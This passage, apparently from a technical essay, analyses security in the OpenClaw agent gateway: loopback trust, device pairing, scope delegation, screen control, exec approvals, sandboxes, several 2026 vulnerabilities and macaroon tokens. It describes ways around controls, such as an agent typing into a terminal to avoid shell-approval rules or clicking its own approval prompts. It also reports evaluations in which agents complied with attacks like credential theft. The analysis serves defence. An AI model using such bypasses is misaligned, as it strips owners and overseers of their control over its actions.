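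A reverse proxy, a server that accepts outside requests and forwards them to a program behind it, causes similar confusion. If it runs on the same laptop as the gateway, remote requests reach the gateway from 127.0.0.1. Proxies usually add headers that record where a request began. In OpenClaw's *Gateway-owned pairing*, a connection with any such header is not treated as loopback, so a person must approve the device. A forwarding program that leaves out these headers could still make a remote caller look local.

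The February fix deliberately kept support for connections through a trusted proxy. Vulners' *PT-2026-25083* describes how a page from an untrusted site could still avoid the origin check if its connection came through such a proxy. Version 2026.3.11 closed this route (OpenClaw Watch, 2026). GitLab's *GHSA-vvgp-4c28-m3jm* (2026) describes a gateway in trusted-proxy mode that skipped its device checks for any client calling itself the control page. A node that had logged in could use that name to connect without approval. As in ClawJacked, the gateway selected its checks based on a name the caller had chosen.

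Software can also mistake a public address for a local one. NVD's *CVE-2026-28395* describes a relay that treated a wildcard address, which covers every network interface on the machine, as loopback. The relay accepted connections from other machines, although its developers had meant to keep it private. Version 2026.2.12 fixed the flaw.

### From addresses to keys

OpenClaw has since narrowed what it accepts as local. In early 2026, OpenClaw's *Gateway Protocol* counted loopback connections as local, along with connections through the host's own address on a tailnet, the private network that Tailscale creates between a person's devices, but not connections from other devices on the tailnet. This was meant to let programs on the laptop connect without approval even if the owner had set the gateway to listen on its tailnet address. By September 2026, OpenClaw treated connections through the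 host's tailnet or office-network address as remote, even when they came from the same machine. Those connections now need approval, and automatic approval is mainly for direct loopback connections.

All connections must now sign the gateway's challenge, not just remote ones as before. The gateway derives the device's identity from the public key that matches the signature, so a client can't impersonate the owner's phone by copying the phone's name.

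However, signing alone would not have stopped ClawJacked. Luz's script signed every attempt with a new key it had generated, so its signatures were valid. A key is useful evidence only after someone has linked it to a device they trust, and the gateway skipped that step by granting approval silently.

OpenClaw has two ways to make that link without asking a person each time. One is to verify the key over SSH. Suppose the owner adds a desktop computer at home as a node:

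1. The desktop asks to join and presents its public key.
2. The gateway logs in to the desktop over SSH, using access the owner has already set up, and reads the device identity stored there.
3. If that identity matches the key in the request exactly, the gateway approves the desktop. Otherwise the owner has to decide.

The SSH login must work without anyone typing a password, and the desktop must prove that it is the machine the laptop already recognises. A key match shows that the key is stored under the owner's account on a computer the owner controls. This is much stronger evidence than a network address, though malware running under the same account would also pass. The gateway attempts the check only for private network addresses, but neither the address nor a working SSH connection is enough for approval. The feature is on by default, which OpenClaw does not regard as a vulnerability.

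The other method lets an owner list a range of trusted addresses, and the gateway automatically approves new nodes from that range. For example, 192.168.1.0/24, a common range on home networks, covers the 256 addresses beginning with 192.168.1. No range is set by default. The method applies only to nodes joining for the first time that request no scopes. Browsers and operator clients still need manual approval, as does any device that later changes its key or asks for a wider role. Neither this method nor SSH verification accepts the artificial addresses that OpenClaw's own tunnel assigns to devices, because those addresses don't show where a device is.

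With such a range, a visitor's phone on the home Wi-Fi could become a node without anyone approving it, though it would not be authorised to control the gateway. OpenClaw's *Node pairing* also separates permission to connect from approval of the commands a node may offer, so admitting the phone does not by itself let the agent use every command the phone advertises. The owner must still trust everyone on the network enough to let their devices join as nodes, which may be reasonable at home but would be hard to justify in a shared office.

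### Should location ever decide?

Zero-trust security holds that a request's network location should never be enough to allow it. Google's BeyondCorp, an influential version, bases access on the user's identity and the condition of their device. Silverlock, in *The Agent Access Model*, describes location under BeyondCorp as "one signal among many, not a verdict", and proposes going further with agents by authorising each action separately. Cloudflare, which published the proposal, sells network security products, but the argument does not depend on them.

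ClawJacked supports the argument. When a connection's source address was local, the OpenClaw gateway did not ask the owner about a new device or count wrong passwords. Both defences therefore failed together when a local address turned out to be weaker evidence of trust than the designers had assumed. Windows uses location more safely, because its rule only takes rights away from someone who has already logged in. Wrongly treating a connection as remote in Windows inconveniences an administrator, whereas wrongly treating one as local in OpenClaw could let a stranger become an administrator.

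Still, a system that ignores location needs some other way to approve the first device, because a new gateway has no approved device from which the owner could do it. The owner may also lose the only approved device later, or find that the company's login server is down. Someone must then be able to regain control without the usual credentials, and the machine itself is the obvious place to do it.

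A local path need not add much risk if it requires control of the owner's account. Anyone who can edit the gateway's configuration files is already effectively an administrator, so letting them approve a first device gives them no new power. The command-line program could prove that control by reading a secret from a file that only the owner's account can open. Web pages and ordinary users with other accounts on the laptop can connect to 127.0.0.1, but they can't read the file. Malware running under the owner's account could read it, but it could also change the configuration directly. This approach still works over SSH on a rented server, where a rule requiring someone at the keyboard would be useless.

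OpenClaw's present rules come fairly close to this, but still place some trust in loopback. A direct loopback connection can still qualify for automatic approval, and internal programs with the shared password can connect from the same machine without a device key. The February fix removed the exemption from limits on password attempts only for browsers, so in that release another user of the laptop could presumably still run an ordinary program and guess at full speed. The remaining exemption is useful for recovery, because a hostile page that uses up the browser's attempts should not lock the owner out of the command line. A long random secret would make the exemption much less dangerous.

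For a phone, OpenClaw can display the set-up information as a QR code. Scanning it requires a view of the screen, which is some evidence that the person is present, though a screenshot would also work. The built-in set-up process gives the phone its node token and a limited operator token that does not allow it to administer the gateway or approve other devices. Someone who obtains the code from a screenshot therefore gains less access than the script in ClawJacked did.

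Emergency access is harder to limit because the owner may need to repair anything. The early 2026 documentation included a setting, "dangerouslyDisableDeviceAuth", that let the control page connect without a device identity. The name is a clear enough warning to whoever turns it on, but the setting has no built-in expiry, so the owner has to remember to turn it off after the repair.

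## Powers over the local device

Once the gateway accepts a caller, the caller's power over a machine depends on which commands that machine offers. Suppose the owner's home Mac has joined the gateway as a node. A command that reports the Mac's model reveals little, but a shell command can read, change or delete any file that the owner's account can.

OpenClaw requires certain scopes to approve a command that a device offers, and sometimes different ones to use it afterwards.

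| Power | What it reaches | Scopes to approve it | Scope to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No commands | Nothing yet | pairing | None |
| Status and notices | Details of the device, messages shown on it | pairing and write | write |
| Location and personal records | Position, contacts, calendar, recent photos | pairing and write | write |
| Camera | New photos and video | pairing and write | write |
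| Folder listing | Names of files on the device | pairing and admin | admin |
| Browser relay | A browser on the device | pairing and admin | admin |
| Screen and keyboard | Anything the logged-in person could see, click or type | pairing and write | write |
| Shell | Any program the account can run, any file it can open | pairing and admin | write |

An administrator must approve the shell once before the Mac can offer it. After that, a client needs only write to send commands to the shell, subject to any rules on the Mac itself. A client still needs admin to tie a new conversation's shell to a particular device.

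OpenClaw's *Node command policy* adds a restriction on some commands that intrude on privacy. The gateway blocks taking photos, recording the screen, reading health summaries and sending or searching text messages until someone names the command in its configuration, which requires admin access. It does not require this step for reading the device's location, contacts or recent photos, or an Android phone's call log. By default, an agent may therefore fetch the latest photo from a phone but not take a new one, although the existing photo could easily be more private. Even an allowed command works only if the device offers it, and the current Mac app does not offer the commands for personal records.

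### One click on another machine

Suppose the owner asks the agent to export last month's invoices from an accounting program on the Mac, and the program works only with a mouse. The agent has to click a button marked "Export". For that click to happen:

1. The Mac must offer screen control. OpenClaw's Mac app has a switch for this, "Allow Computer Control", which is on by default according to OpenClaw's *Computer use*.
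2. Someone must approve the command at the gateway. If the Mac joined through the SSH check, the gateway has already approved whatever commands the Mac offered at that point, without asking anyone.
3. The gateway's list of permitted commands must include screen control. It does by default for macOS, Windows and Linux. A deployer can block the command, and a block overrides every other setting.
4. The caller must have the write scope, and the agent must have the screen-control tool. A set-up that limits the agent to coding tools leaves it out.
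5. macOS must have given the OpenClaw app two permissions: Accessibility, to control other programs, and Screen Recording, to see them. The default driver, the component that performs the clicks, also needs permission to generate mouse and keyboard events.

The agent then chooses a point on its latest screenshot and sends the coordinates with that screenshot's identifier. OpenClaw rejects the click if the identifier is wrong or the display has changed, for example because someone has reconnected the monitor. It can't detect that a program has redrawn its window since the screenshot, so a click meant for "Export" could land on a button that has since appeared in the same place.

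All five permissions remain in force between clicks, and none requires asking the owner about an individual click. OpenClaw classes some actions as high-risk, such as forcing a program to quit or downloading a file in a browser, but this doesn't add a prompt. If the Mac already offered screen control when it joined through the SSH check, the macOS permissions may be the only step that required action from the owner. An earlier version of OpenClaw's *Computer use* called the command "dangerous by default" and said it stayed off the gateway's list until someone explicitly enabled it.

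The owner also gets less help in taking back control of a Mac than of a rented cloud desktop. When a person takes control of a cloud desktop through OpenClaw's viewing panel, the agent's input stops and OpenClaw cancels any pending clicks. OpenClaw doesn't do this for ordinary paired computers such as the Mac.

### Can a click do less than a shell?

OpenClaw requires the admin scope for each use of the browser relay but only the write scope for a click. A caller who can click and type can open a terminal window and enter any command the logged-in account may run. The caller can also use the browser on the screen, including any site where the owner is already logged in. If scopes are supposed to reflect how much a caller can reach, clicking should require a higher scope than the browser relay.

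An agent can also avoid the rules for shell commands by typing into a terminal window. Those rules apply to commands sent through the agent's shell tool, whereas typed text reaches the Mac as keystrokes. OpenClaw's high-risk groups do not include ordinary typing. One of its two Mac drivers, CUA, can control OpenClaw's own windows, which in principle might include one asking the owner to approve a command.

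Some arguments support the present order. Clicking is slower than sending a shell command and needs a model that can interpret screenshots, and a person at the Mac can watch it happen. The agent may also lack the password for tasks that need an administrator. The browser relay may be able to work out of sight, which would justify a stricter rule. On a default installation, a client with write access can also already ask the agent to run shell commands.

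But these points mostly affect how convenient or noticeable the attack is. A Mac at home is often unattended, and the owner's account can open most of the owner's files without an administrator's password. Screen control lets a caller run arbitrary code, so it is admin-like whatever scope OpenClaw assigns to it. The rule for approving screen control matters more than the rule for each click, because on a Mac that has already joined, someone with the pairing and write scopes can't approve a shell but can approve screen control and use it to open one.

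### Approving a shell command

The rules for shell commands are stored in a file on the machine that runs the commands. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes three main settings, which can differ for each agent. "Security" determines whether the agent may run no commands ("deny"), only those on a list ("allowlist") or any command ("full"). "Ask" determines when to prompt a person, for instance only when a command isn't on the list. "AskFallback" determines what happens when a prompt is necessary but nobody can answer it.

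OpenClaw's default set-up for a single trusted operator uses "full" and turns prompts off. The developers describe this as a deliberate choice for convenience. This is reasonable, since constant prompts would make the agent tedious to use and people may approve them without reading. But the approval system then protects owners only after they have turned it on.

Because the file is kept on the Mac, someone who can only send ordinary commands through the gateway can't relax the Mac's rules. However, a node may offer commands for reading and changing these settings remotely, and an administrator can approve those commands. An agent that can write to the owner's files on the Mac could presumably edit the rules directly.

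GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-6x2m-hqfw-hvpj* (2026) explains that OpenClaw did not tie an owner's approval of a command to a particular device, so even a careful owner could approve more than intended. Suppose the owner has two nodes, the Mac and an old test machine, and approves a command that deletes the folder "exports" on the test machine. Someone could have reused that approval to run the same command on the Mac, where "exports" might hold the only copy of the invoices.

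The flaw affected versions up to 2026.2.22-2. Version 2026.2.23 records the device's identifier with the approval and refuses to run the command if the identifier doesn't match. The database rates the flaw 6.9 out of 10, on the assumption that an attacker could make only limited changes to data. The harm is hard to assess in general because it depends on what the owner had approved. Replaying a deletion, for example, could do much more damage than replaying a command that lists a folder.

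### What an approval must be bound to

The approval in this example had the same weakness as the compiler's license at Tymshare, because the caller could choose the target separately. To prevent this, an approval should specify the device, the full command with its arguments, the folder it runs in and the agent that requested it. It should also expire after one use, unless the owner has knowingly agreed to more.

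A program's name is not enough to identify it safely either. GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-7f4q-9rqh-x36p* describes a flaw in OpenClaw's optional approval list on Macs. If the owner had listed "echo", a standard command that prints text, OpenClaw also trusted any other program called "echo", including one in the folder where the agent was working. An attacker who could put a file there could name it "echo" and have it run without a prompt. The database rates the flaw 7.8 on one version of the standard severity scale and 5.1 on a newer one. Listing the program's full location would have avoided the problem.

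Scripts are harder to approve safely because the agent could replace a file's contents between the approval and the run. If the agent asks to run "python totals.py" and the owner reads totals.py before agreeing, the approval should cover only the version the owner read. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* says that the software won't create an approval unless it can identify exactly one local file to tie it to.

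An approved script, totals.py, may load a second file, helper.py, that the owner never opened. OpenClaw ties an approval to the exact request and tries to include a file named directly in the command, but it does not track everything a script might load, so a change to helper.py could alter what the approved command does. Fixing this completely would be difficult because a program can decide what to load while it is running. OpenClaw recommends a sandbox when a strong security boundary is needed.

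### Sandboxes and separate accounts

A sandbox limits what a command can reach, so it still helps when someone approves the wrong command. OpenClaw requires a separate sandbox for each guest, which keeps guests' files apart even when they use the same agent. All of one guest's conversations share the same sandbox. If the deployer has let the agent write to its main workspace, OpenClaw makes that workspace read-only for guests so that one guest cannot leave files there for another.

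The sandbox requirement is difficult to remove. OpenClaw records it with the identity of the person who started the conversation, before any work begins, and later changes to that person's role do not affect it. The colleague can't avoid the sandbox by joining a conversation that already runs on the host, even if the owner invites them. OpenClaw refuses to continue without a sandbox, which will sometimes be a nuisance, but falling back to the host would give an attacker a reason to break the sandbox.

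However, the sandbox applies only to the shell and file tools, and OpenClaw documents several ways around it. Code that runs inside the gateway process is not contained unless the deployer switches to a contained engine called QuickJS. If guests may choose a model that runs through another company's command-line program, such as Claude CLI, that program uses its own tools on the host. Cloud workers receive the agent's shared GitHub identity even if the deployer has withheld it from the sandbox. Deployers who know about these routes can close them with settings.

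OpenClaw also leaves screen control out of an ordinary sandboxed agent's tools. A deployer who adds it would undo much of the sandbox's benefit, because an agent whose shell commands are confined to the sandbox could then open a terminal on the real desktop.

A separate operating-system account for the agent is another kind of barrier, and would help protect OpenClaw's CUA driver on the Mac. The driver receives instructions through a channel in a folder that only the owner's account can open. This keeps out remote clients and other people with accounts on the Mac, but OpenClaw acknowledges that it does not contain programs running under the owner's account. Such a program might find the channel and operate the screen without going through the gateway. If the agent's shell ran under its own account, ordinary file permissions would block it from the channel. The owner would then have to share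 each file the agent needed, which is inconvenient but close to what least privilege requires.

Anthropic's *Computer use*, written for developers who build on its model Claude, goes further and recommends a dedicated virtual machine or container with minimal privileges, no access to login details and a short list of permitted websites. This setup is sensible for testing software but would be of little use for the task in this example, because the accounting program and its invoices are on the owner's real desktop.

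### Permissions in macOS, Windows and Android

Operating systems have their own permissions for programs that view or control the screen. On macOS, these permissions belong to the OpenClaw app rather than to a particular agent or job. The app starts the CUA driver itself so that the driver inherits them. If another program started the driver, macOS would treat the driver as a separate program that needed its own permissions. As with access to files, macOS can't distinguish a click prompted by the owner from one prompted by a hostile web page.

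OpenClaw's screen control on Windows and Linux depends on an optional plugin, which the project still calls experimental. The plugin works in a desktop session with that session's permissions, so installing it does not give the agent its own account. On Android, the OpenClaw app offers commands for viewing and operating the phone's screen only while its Accessibility Control setting is on. The gateway then permits those commands by default, so access depends mainly on that setting.

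Claude's desktop app offers finer control. According to Anthropic's *Computer use safety*, Claude requests permission before using each application, and some applications are off-limits by default. The owner could allow the accounting program and refuse the terminal, which would answer much of the objection to treating clicks as a minor power. But Claude's own software applies these limits, so they do not restrict other programs with the same macOS permissions. Anthropic also trains Claude to avoid risky actions, such as transferring money, but warns that this training is imperfect.

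Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can also control the screen when run from the command line. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI* describes this as a research preview for macOS, available on two individual plans. Screen control works only in an interactive session, so a scheduled script can't use it in the mode meant for unattended use. This rules out some unattended jobs, though it doesn't prove that a person is watching.

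### Tests of agents with the user's rights

How much damage an agent can do also depends on how readily it follows harmful orders. In April, Wang, Gao and colleagues tested OpenClaw and five products based on it (*A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants*, 2026), using 205 test cases in 13 categories that roughly follow the stages of an attack on a company's network. The table shows how many attacks succeeded against OpenClaw with two models, and against KimiClaw, a version run by the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

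| Category | Cases | OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 mini | OpenClaw with Kimi K2.5 | KimiClaw with Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 14 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
| Obtaining attack tools | 14 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Initial access | 11 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Running malicious code | 12 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Persistence after a restart | 20 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Gaining higher privileges | 10 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Avoiding detection | 28 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
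| Stealing credentials | 14 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Exploring the system | 29 | 16 | 14 | 20 |
| Moving to other machines | 12 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Collecting sensitive data | 11 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Sending data out | 15 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Destroying or altering data | 15 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 205 | 40 | 50 | 84 |

The high figures for reconnaissance and exploration are less alarming than they look because they include commands an owner might reasonably want the agent to run, such as "ifconfig", which displays a computer's network connections. An attacker can use the same information to plan a break-in, but the command alone doesn't show who is asking or why. Searching the shell's history for passwords, which Kimi K2.5 did in one test, is a clearer failure. Kimi K2.5 complied with 4 of the 14 attempts to steal credentials, while GPT-5.4 mini refused all 14.

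KimiClaw let through 84 attacks, while OpenClaw, running the same model, let through 50. Most of the difference came from attacks that involved obtaining tools, running malicious code or moving to other machines. This suggests that the software around the model matters a good deal. Across all six products, the overall attack success rate ranged from 16% for MaxClaw to 55% for QClaw, but this isn't a fair ranking because the companies used different models. Some categories also have only 10 or 12 cases, so a single result changes the rate considerably.

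Wang and colleagues also found that attackers could get outside the workspace to which OpenClaw was supposed to confine file access, using a path that led to a higher folder or a link that pointed elsewhere. This failure did not depend only on the model's judgement. A program that restricts file access has to check where a path leads as well as how it begins. The evaluation otherwise compared models and products rather than permission settings, so its results can't be used to estimate how many attacks a sandbox or an approval prompt would have stopped.

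Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Security Engineering of OpenClaw*, tried in June to measure the authority itself. They scored an agent's privilege at each stage of a task as

privilege = α × (number of credentials) + β × log(number of available actions + 1)

where α and β are weights. "Privilege drift" is the total change in this score over the task. The average drift was 0.03 in normal use and 0.21 when attackers added instructions to the agent's input.

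The increase suggests that injected text can lead an agent to gain authority, but its size is hard to interpret because the study does not report the weights. An attack that exposes one more credential adds α to the score, while one that takes the agent from 9 available actions to 19 adds β × log 2. Readers cannot tell which of these counts as worse, or what a drift of 0.21 means in practice. The formula also gives every credential the same value, whether it opens a weather service or a bank account.

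The results are inconsistent about how much the defences help. One table shows them reducing average drift by 0.12, from 0.21 to 0.09, but another table and the abstract give a reduction of 0.02. The abstract also mislabels the attack success rates against three models, between 31% and 37%, as success rates for the defences. It claims privilege grows faster as attackers become more capable, but the correlation between capability and drift is weak (0.235) and based on nine data points.

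A similar problem affects the study's most striking result, that attacks succeeded 24% of the time against one agent and 86% against seven when any agent could trigger an action. With three agents, the reported rates are 57% if any one can act and 33% if at least half, meaning two, must agree. Attackers must therefore have compromised at least two agents in 33% of trials and one agent in a further 24% (57% minus 33%), an average of at least 0.90 compromised agents per trial. But three agents that each fail 24% of the time should average only 0.72. Either the agents in the groups were more vulnerable than the single agent, or some of the figures are wrong.

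Even with consistent figures, the measure would miss much of what can go wrong on the owner's laptop. Rises and falls in the score cancel out when drift is summed, so an agent that gains a credential, uses it and then loses it ends with zero drift. An agent that follows instructions on a hostile web page and emails out invoices.csv, using a file tool and a mail account it already had, also ends with zero drift.

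## Pairing and delegation: nobody may grant more than they hold

Restricting the colleague's browser achieves little if the colleague can use it to approve a tablet as an administrator and then switch to the tablet. Approving a device delegates authority, so it should follow the rule of attenuation, under which a principal may pass on no more authority than it holds.

### The rule and its proof

An approval is valid only if

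requested scopes ⊆ approver's scopes

where ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second. The gateway has to expand each scope into the scopes it includes before it compares them, as it does with session caps. For operator devices, OpenClaw puts the rule this way: an approver can "only mint or preserve scopes the caller already holds". Someone with pairing and write can therefore approve a tablet for read, which write includes, but not for approvals.

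Suppose an approver with scopes S₀ approves a device with scopes S₁, which approves another with scopes S₂, and so on up to Sₙ.

1. If every approval obeys the rule, then S₁ ⊆ S₀, S₂ ⊆ S₁, and so on up to Sₙ ⊆ Sₙ₋₁.
2. A subset of a subset is also a subset of the original set, so Sₙ ⊆ S₀.

The last device in a delegation chain can't hold more authority than the root, however long the chain is. A device might collect scopes from two approvers, but it then holds no more than the two roots hold between them.

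The proof is easy, but it assumes that every route makes the check, which is hard to guarantee. If one route skips it, a device can gain excess scopes there and then pass them on through approvals that follow the rule. A scope can also give more power than it appears to, as write does on a default gateway. The rule applies at the moment of approval, so it does not withdraw the tablet's scopes if the approver later loses them.

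### Pairing a phone

Suppose the owner buys a new phone and pairs it by hand, using a computer that is already approved as an administrator. In OpenClaw, this takes six steps:

1. The phone creates a pair of keys and derives its device ID from a fingerprint of the public one.
2. It connects as a node and signs the gateway's one-time challenge. The gateway rejects an old signature, an answer to a different challenge or a device ID that doesn't match the key.
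3. The gateway has no record of this key, so it stores a pending request, which expires after five minutes.
4. The owner reviews the request and approves it. OpenClaw's Mac app displays the device's name, platform, address and requested access, and pressing Return alone does not approve anything.
5. The gateway records the key with the node role and issues a device token for that device and role. The phone saves the token for later connections.
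6. When the phone next connects, it declares its commands and the gateway creates a separate request for them. This request does not expire, but the phone can't run any command until someone approves it.

Since version 2026.3.31, completing the first five steps no longer makes a device's commands available. OpenClaw also drops any commands that callers send before the last approval, so they don't all run as soon as the owner agrees.

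The weak point is the owner's judgement in step 4. The device supplies its own name, so anyone who can reach the gateway could send a request called "Owner's new phone" in the same five minutes. The owner can compare the full device identity, though few people are likely to. An experimental kind of invitation in OpenClaw makes the check easier by having the owner compare a six-digit code.

An administrator can also approve a device in advance by creating a set-up code that works once and lasts ten minutes. When a computer joins as a node, the code approves both the device and the commands it first offers, including a shell. This is consistent with the attenuation rule, because an administrator could have approved each of those things separately, but the code should be guarded as carefully as a password. By default, direct local connections skip the approval prompt, so whoever controls the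 host in effect approves them.

Suppose the phone also has an operator token for read, and the owner now wants to send messages from it. The phone requests write when it reconnects. The gateway creates a new pending request instead of widening the existing grant, and the approver must hold both pairing and write. Someone using the browser control page can similarly request admin with a button. If the person's named role rules out admin, the gateway denies the request without putting it to an approver. Otherwise, once the request is approved, the gateway checks the role again before it hands over the new token, in case an administrator has demoted the person in the meantime.

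### Who may approve what

OpenClaw's requirements depend on the role and access that the device wants. An approver with admin meets all of them.

| Request | What the approver needs |
|---|---|
| A new operator device, or wider scopes for an existing one | pairing and every scope requested |
| An operator device that wants admin | admin |
| Repair of an operator device that lists no scopes | pairing and every scope carried over from its old token |
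| A new device joining as a node | admin |
| The commands of a node that has joined | pairing, plus write or admin for some commands |

The subset rule can't protect nodes by itself. A node requests no operator scopes, and the empty set is a subset of every set, so anyone allowed to approve devices would pass the test for any node. OpenClaw therefore adds requirements based on the commands the node declares.

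Only an administrator can approve a shell on the owner's home Mac, because approval lets everyone who already has write access use it. Without this rule, an approver who lacks admin access could give other people a power over the Mac that the approver was never trusted to grant. But this method depends on classifying each command correctly, and OpenClaw classifies screen control as an ordinary command.

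A paired device without admin can manage only its own entry. GitLab's *GHSA-xrq9-jm7v-g9h7* (2026) describes an earlier flaw that let a device with limited pairing rights see and act on other devices' pairing requests. GitLab rated its severity low, and the device still couldn't grant more than its own scopes allowed. But a colleague with such a device could have admitted a stranger's tablet that the owner meant to reject, so attenuation, the rule that nobody may grant more than they hold, needs a separate rule about who may decide on requests.

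### Four flaws in OpenClaw

Between February and April 2026, OpenClaw's developers fixed four flaws in pairing that test different parts of the rule.

According to OSV, the February flaw affected versions 2026.2.22 to 2026.2.24. It let a client with the shared password claim admin for a new device key. The gateway checked the password and the device's signature but did not require anyone to approve the device. In the proof's terms, the chain had no approver at its root, because the device had in effect approved itself. Version 2026.2.25 required pairing for such connections, apart from some existing exceptions for the control page. A requested scope should have no effect until someone with the authority to grant it agrees.

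OSV's *CVE-2026-35639* (2026) describes the most direct violation. A caller with the pairing scope could approve a device for any operator scopes, including admin. The colleague could have requested admin from a tablet, approved the request from a browser that had only pairing, and then used the tablet to run code on the owner's Mac. The gateway checked that the caller was allowed to approve devices, but didn't compare the requested scopes with the caller's own. According to Averlon's *GHSA-hf68-49fm-59cq*, version 2026.3.22 fixes this by having the approval method pass the caller's scopes to the central pairing code, which rejects a request that exceeds them.

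That repair did not cover every route. OpenClaw lets people pair a phone from a chat service such as Telegram. In ClawCentral's procedure for self-hosted OpenClaw, the owner sends the agent "/pair", pastes the set-up code from its reply into the phone app, and then sends "/pair approve". OSV's *CVE-2026-33579* (2026) explains that this last command called the central approval code without passing on the caller's scopes, so someone with pairing rights could again approve an administrator. Version 2026.3.28 fixed the problem.

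GCVE's *GHSA-HC5H-PMR3-3497* (2026) lists every version up to 2026.3.24 as affected, so the first repair may have missed the chat command, although the entry's title describes this flaw as having "reopened" the earlier one. The central code presumably skipped the comparison when scopes were missing. Treating missing scopes as an empty set would have been safer, because the gateway would then have rejected every request for a scope. The chat command would have stopped working for new operator devices, and somebody would soon have noticed.

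OSV's *CVE-2026-42426* (2026) describes a method that was assigned the wrong scope. The gateway let callers with the write scope approve a node's commands, when it should have required the pairing scope. OSV's *GHSA-67mf-f936-ppxf* (2026) adds that the method lacked the admin requirement for nodes that can run programs. A client trusted to send messages could therefore make a shell available on another machine. Version 2026.4.8 fixed both faults. OpenClaw's block on unclassified methods can't catch a method with the wrong scope. Comparing operator scopes wouldn't have caught the mistake either, because a node doesn't request any.

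The severity scores for these flaws depend on who assigned them. GitLab's *CVE-2026-33579* (2026) and *CVE-2026-42426* (2026) use an older version of the standard scale than the numerical scores from GitHub and VulnCheck in this table.

| Flaw | Missing check | Fixed in | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GHSA-553v-f69r-656j | Someone has approved the device | 2026.2.25 | GitHub 5.3 |
| CVE-2026-35639 | The approver holds the scopes requested | 2026.3.22 | GitHub 9.4, VulnCheck 8.7 |
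| CVE-2026-33579 | The same check, for approvals by chat | 2026.3.28 | VulnCheck 9.4, GitLab 9.9 |
| CVE-2026-42426 | The approver has pairing, and admin for a shell | 2026.4.8 | GitHub "moderate", VulnCheck 8.7, GitLab 8.8 |

OSV's *GHSA-hf68-49fm-59cq* (2026) gives GitHub's score for CVE-2026-35639, which is higher than VulnCheck's because it includes damage to systems beyond the gateway. VulnCheck did count such damage for CVE-2026-33579, although both flaws let the same kind of caller create an administrator. The February flaw may have scored low because the shared password already gave full access by another route. An owner deciding which update to install first would learn more from what each flaw allows than from the scores.

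Several other routes had similar gaps. OSV's *CVE-2026-33577* (2026) describes a failure to compare scopes when approving nodes, a flaw that version 2026.3.28 also fixed. Averlon's *GHSA-4jpw-hj22-2xmc*, which lists a score of 10, describes how a caller with only pairing rights could replace the token of a device approved for admin and receive an administrator's token. In July, GitLab's *GHSA-xr4f-mjxj-w6w5* (2026) reported that people allowed to chat with the agent could issue pairing codes without having pairing rights.

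Approving a device, approving its commands, replacing its token and issuing a set-up code can all create authority, and the proof requires a check on each. The best place for the check is the code that writes the grant, since every route must pass through it. OpenClaw's March repair put the check there, but a new route could still defeat it by leaving out the caller's scopes.

### Macaroons: tokens that holders can only narrow

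Another approach is to design the token so that its holder can't widen the access it grants. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) proposed a token of this kind for cloud services. A macaroon carries a list of restrictions, called caveats, and the service that issued it accepts a request only if all of them are met. Anyone who holds a macaroon can add a caveat and pass the result to someone else without contacting the issuer.

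The design relies on a keyed hash called HMAC, which takes a secret key and a message and produces a short signature. Nobody can compute the signature without the key, or recover the key from the signature. In a macaroon, the signature from each step becomes the key for the next.

Suppose a file service on the laptop holds a secret key K. It gives the main agent a macaroon, identified by a random number N, for a folder of invoices. The main agent needs a sub-agent to read one file, so it adds two caveats to the macaroon.

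| Stage | Text in the token | Signature in the token |
|---|---|---|
| As issued | N | s₀ = HMAC(K, N) |
| After the first caveat | N, "file = invoices.csv" | s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "file = invoices.csv") |
| After the second caveat | N, "file = invoices.csv", "operation = read" | s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "operation = read") |

The sub-agent receives only the version in the last row. When it asks to read invoices.csv, the service starts from K and N, computes s₀, s₁ and s₂ in turn, and checks that s₂ matches the signature in the token. It then confirms that the request satisfies both caveats and allows it. If the sub-agent asks to delete the file, the signature still matches, but the service refuses because the request fails the second caveat.

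Suppose a hostile document leads the sub-agent to remove "operation = read" from the token. The service would then expect the signature s₁, but the sub-agent has only s₂ and can't compute s₁ from it. Changing "read" to "write" also fails, because computing the new signature requires s₁. The sub-agent can add a third caveat, using s₂ as the key, but this can't give it more access. If it adds "operation = write", the service will require the operation to be both read and write, so no request will pass.

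A caveat can never expand the set of requests that the token allows, so the attenuation rule holds at every step without an approver's check. *Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials* (López-Alt, 2013) formally defines security for such a scheme and analyses several versions of it. The research prototype AgentCap also applies attenuation to delegation between agents.

A caveat can also require proof from another service. The owner could give the colleague a macaroon that works only with fresh proof from the company's login server that the colleague is still logged in. The colleague's browser would fetch the proof, which is itself a macaroon and might last only seconds. Birgisson and colleagues have the browser tie the proof to the owner's macaroon before sending both with the request. Otherwise a fraudulent service that received the proof could use it with a different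 macaroon.

Macaroons would have prevented some of OpenClaw's flaws but not all. If approving a tablet meant deriving its token from the approver's own, the colleague with only pairing permission could not have produced an administrator's token. The chat command would have been safe only if it derived the new token from the caller's. If it had used a powerful token belonging to the gateway, it would have been a confused deputy, and the new token would have been valid but granted more authority than the caller held. Macaroons would not have helped with the misclassified node method, because the service still has to decide what authority each request requires.

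A macaroon's authority is also narrowed only by its caveats. Birgisson and colleagues describe a storage service that is read-only when it issues its tokens and later adds a delete operation. An old macaroon with no caveat about operations would then permit deletion, unless the service refused that operation to older tokens. OpenClaw's admin scope is deliberately open-ended in the same way.

Macaroons also have practical drawbacks. Anyone who copies one can use it, unless a caveat ties it to a particular device or network address. Only the issuing service can check an HMAC macaroon, because checking requires K and anyone with K can create new tokens. Public-key signatures avoid this but take more computing time. On the server that Birgisson and colleagues tested, an HMAC took 2.8 microseconds and an RSA public-key signature took 458. Madden (2024) pointed out in a talk that macaroons have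 no standard, and described the software library that comes closest to one as quirky and not widely liked.

### Taking authority back

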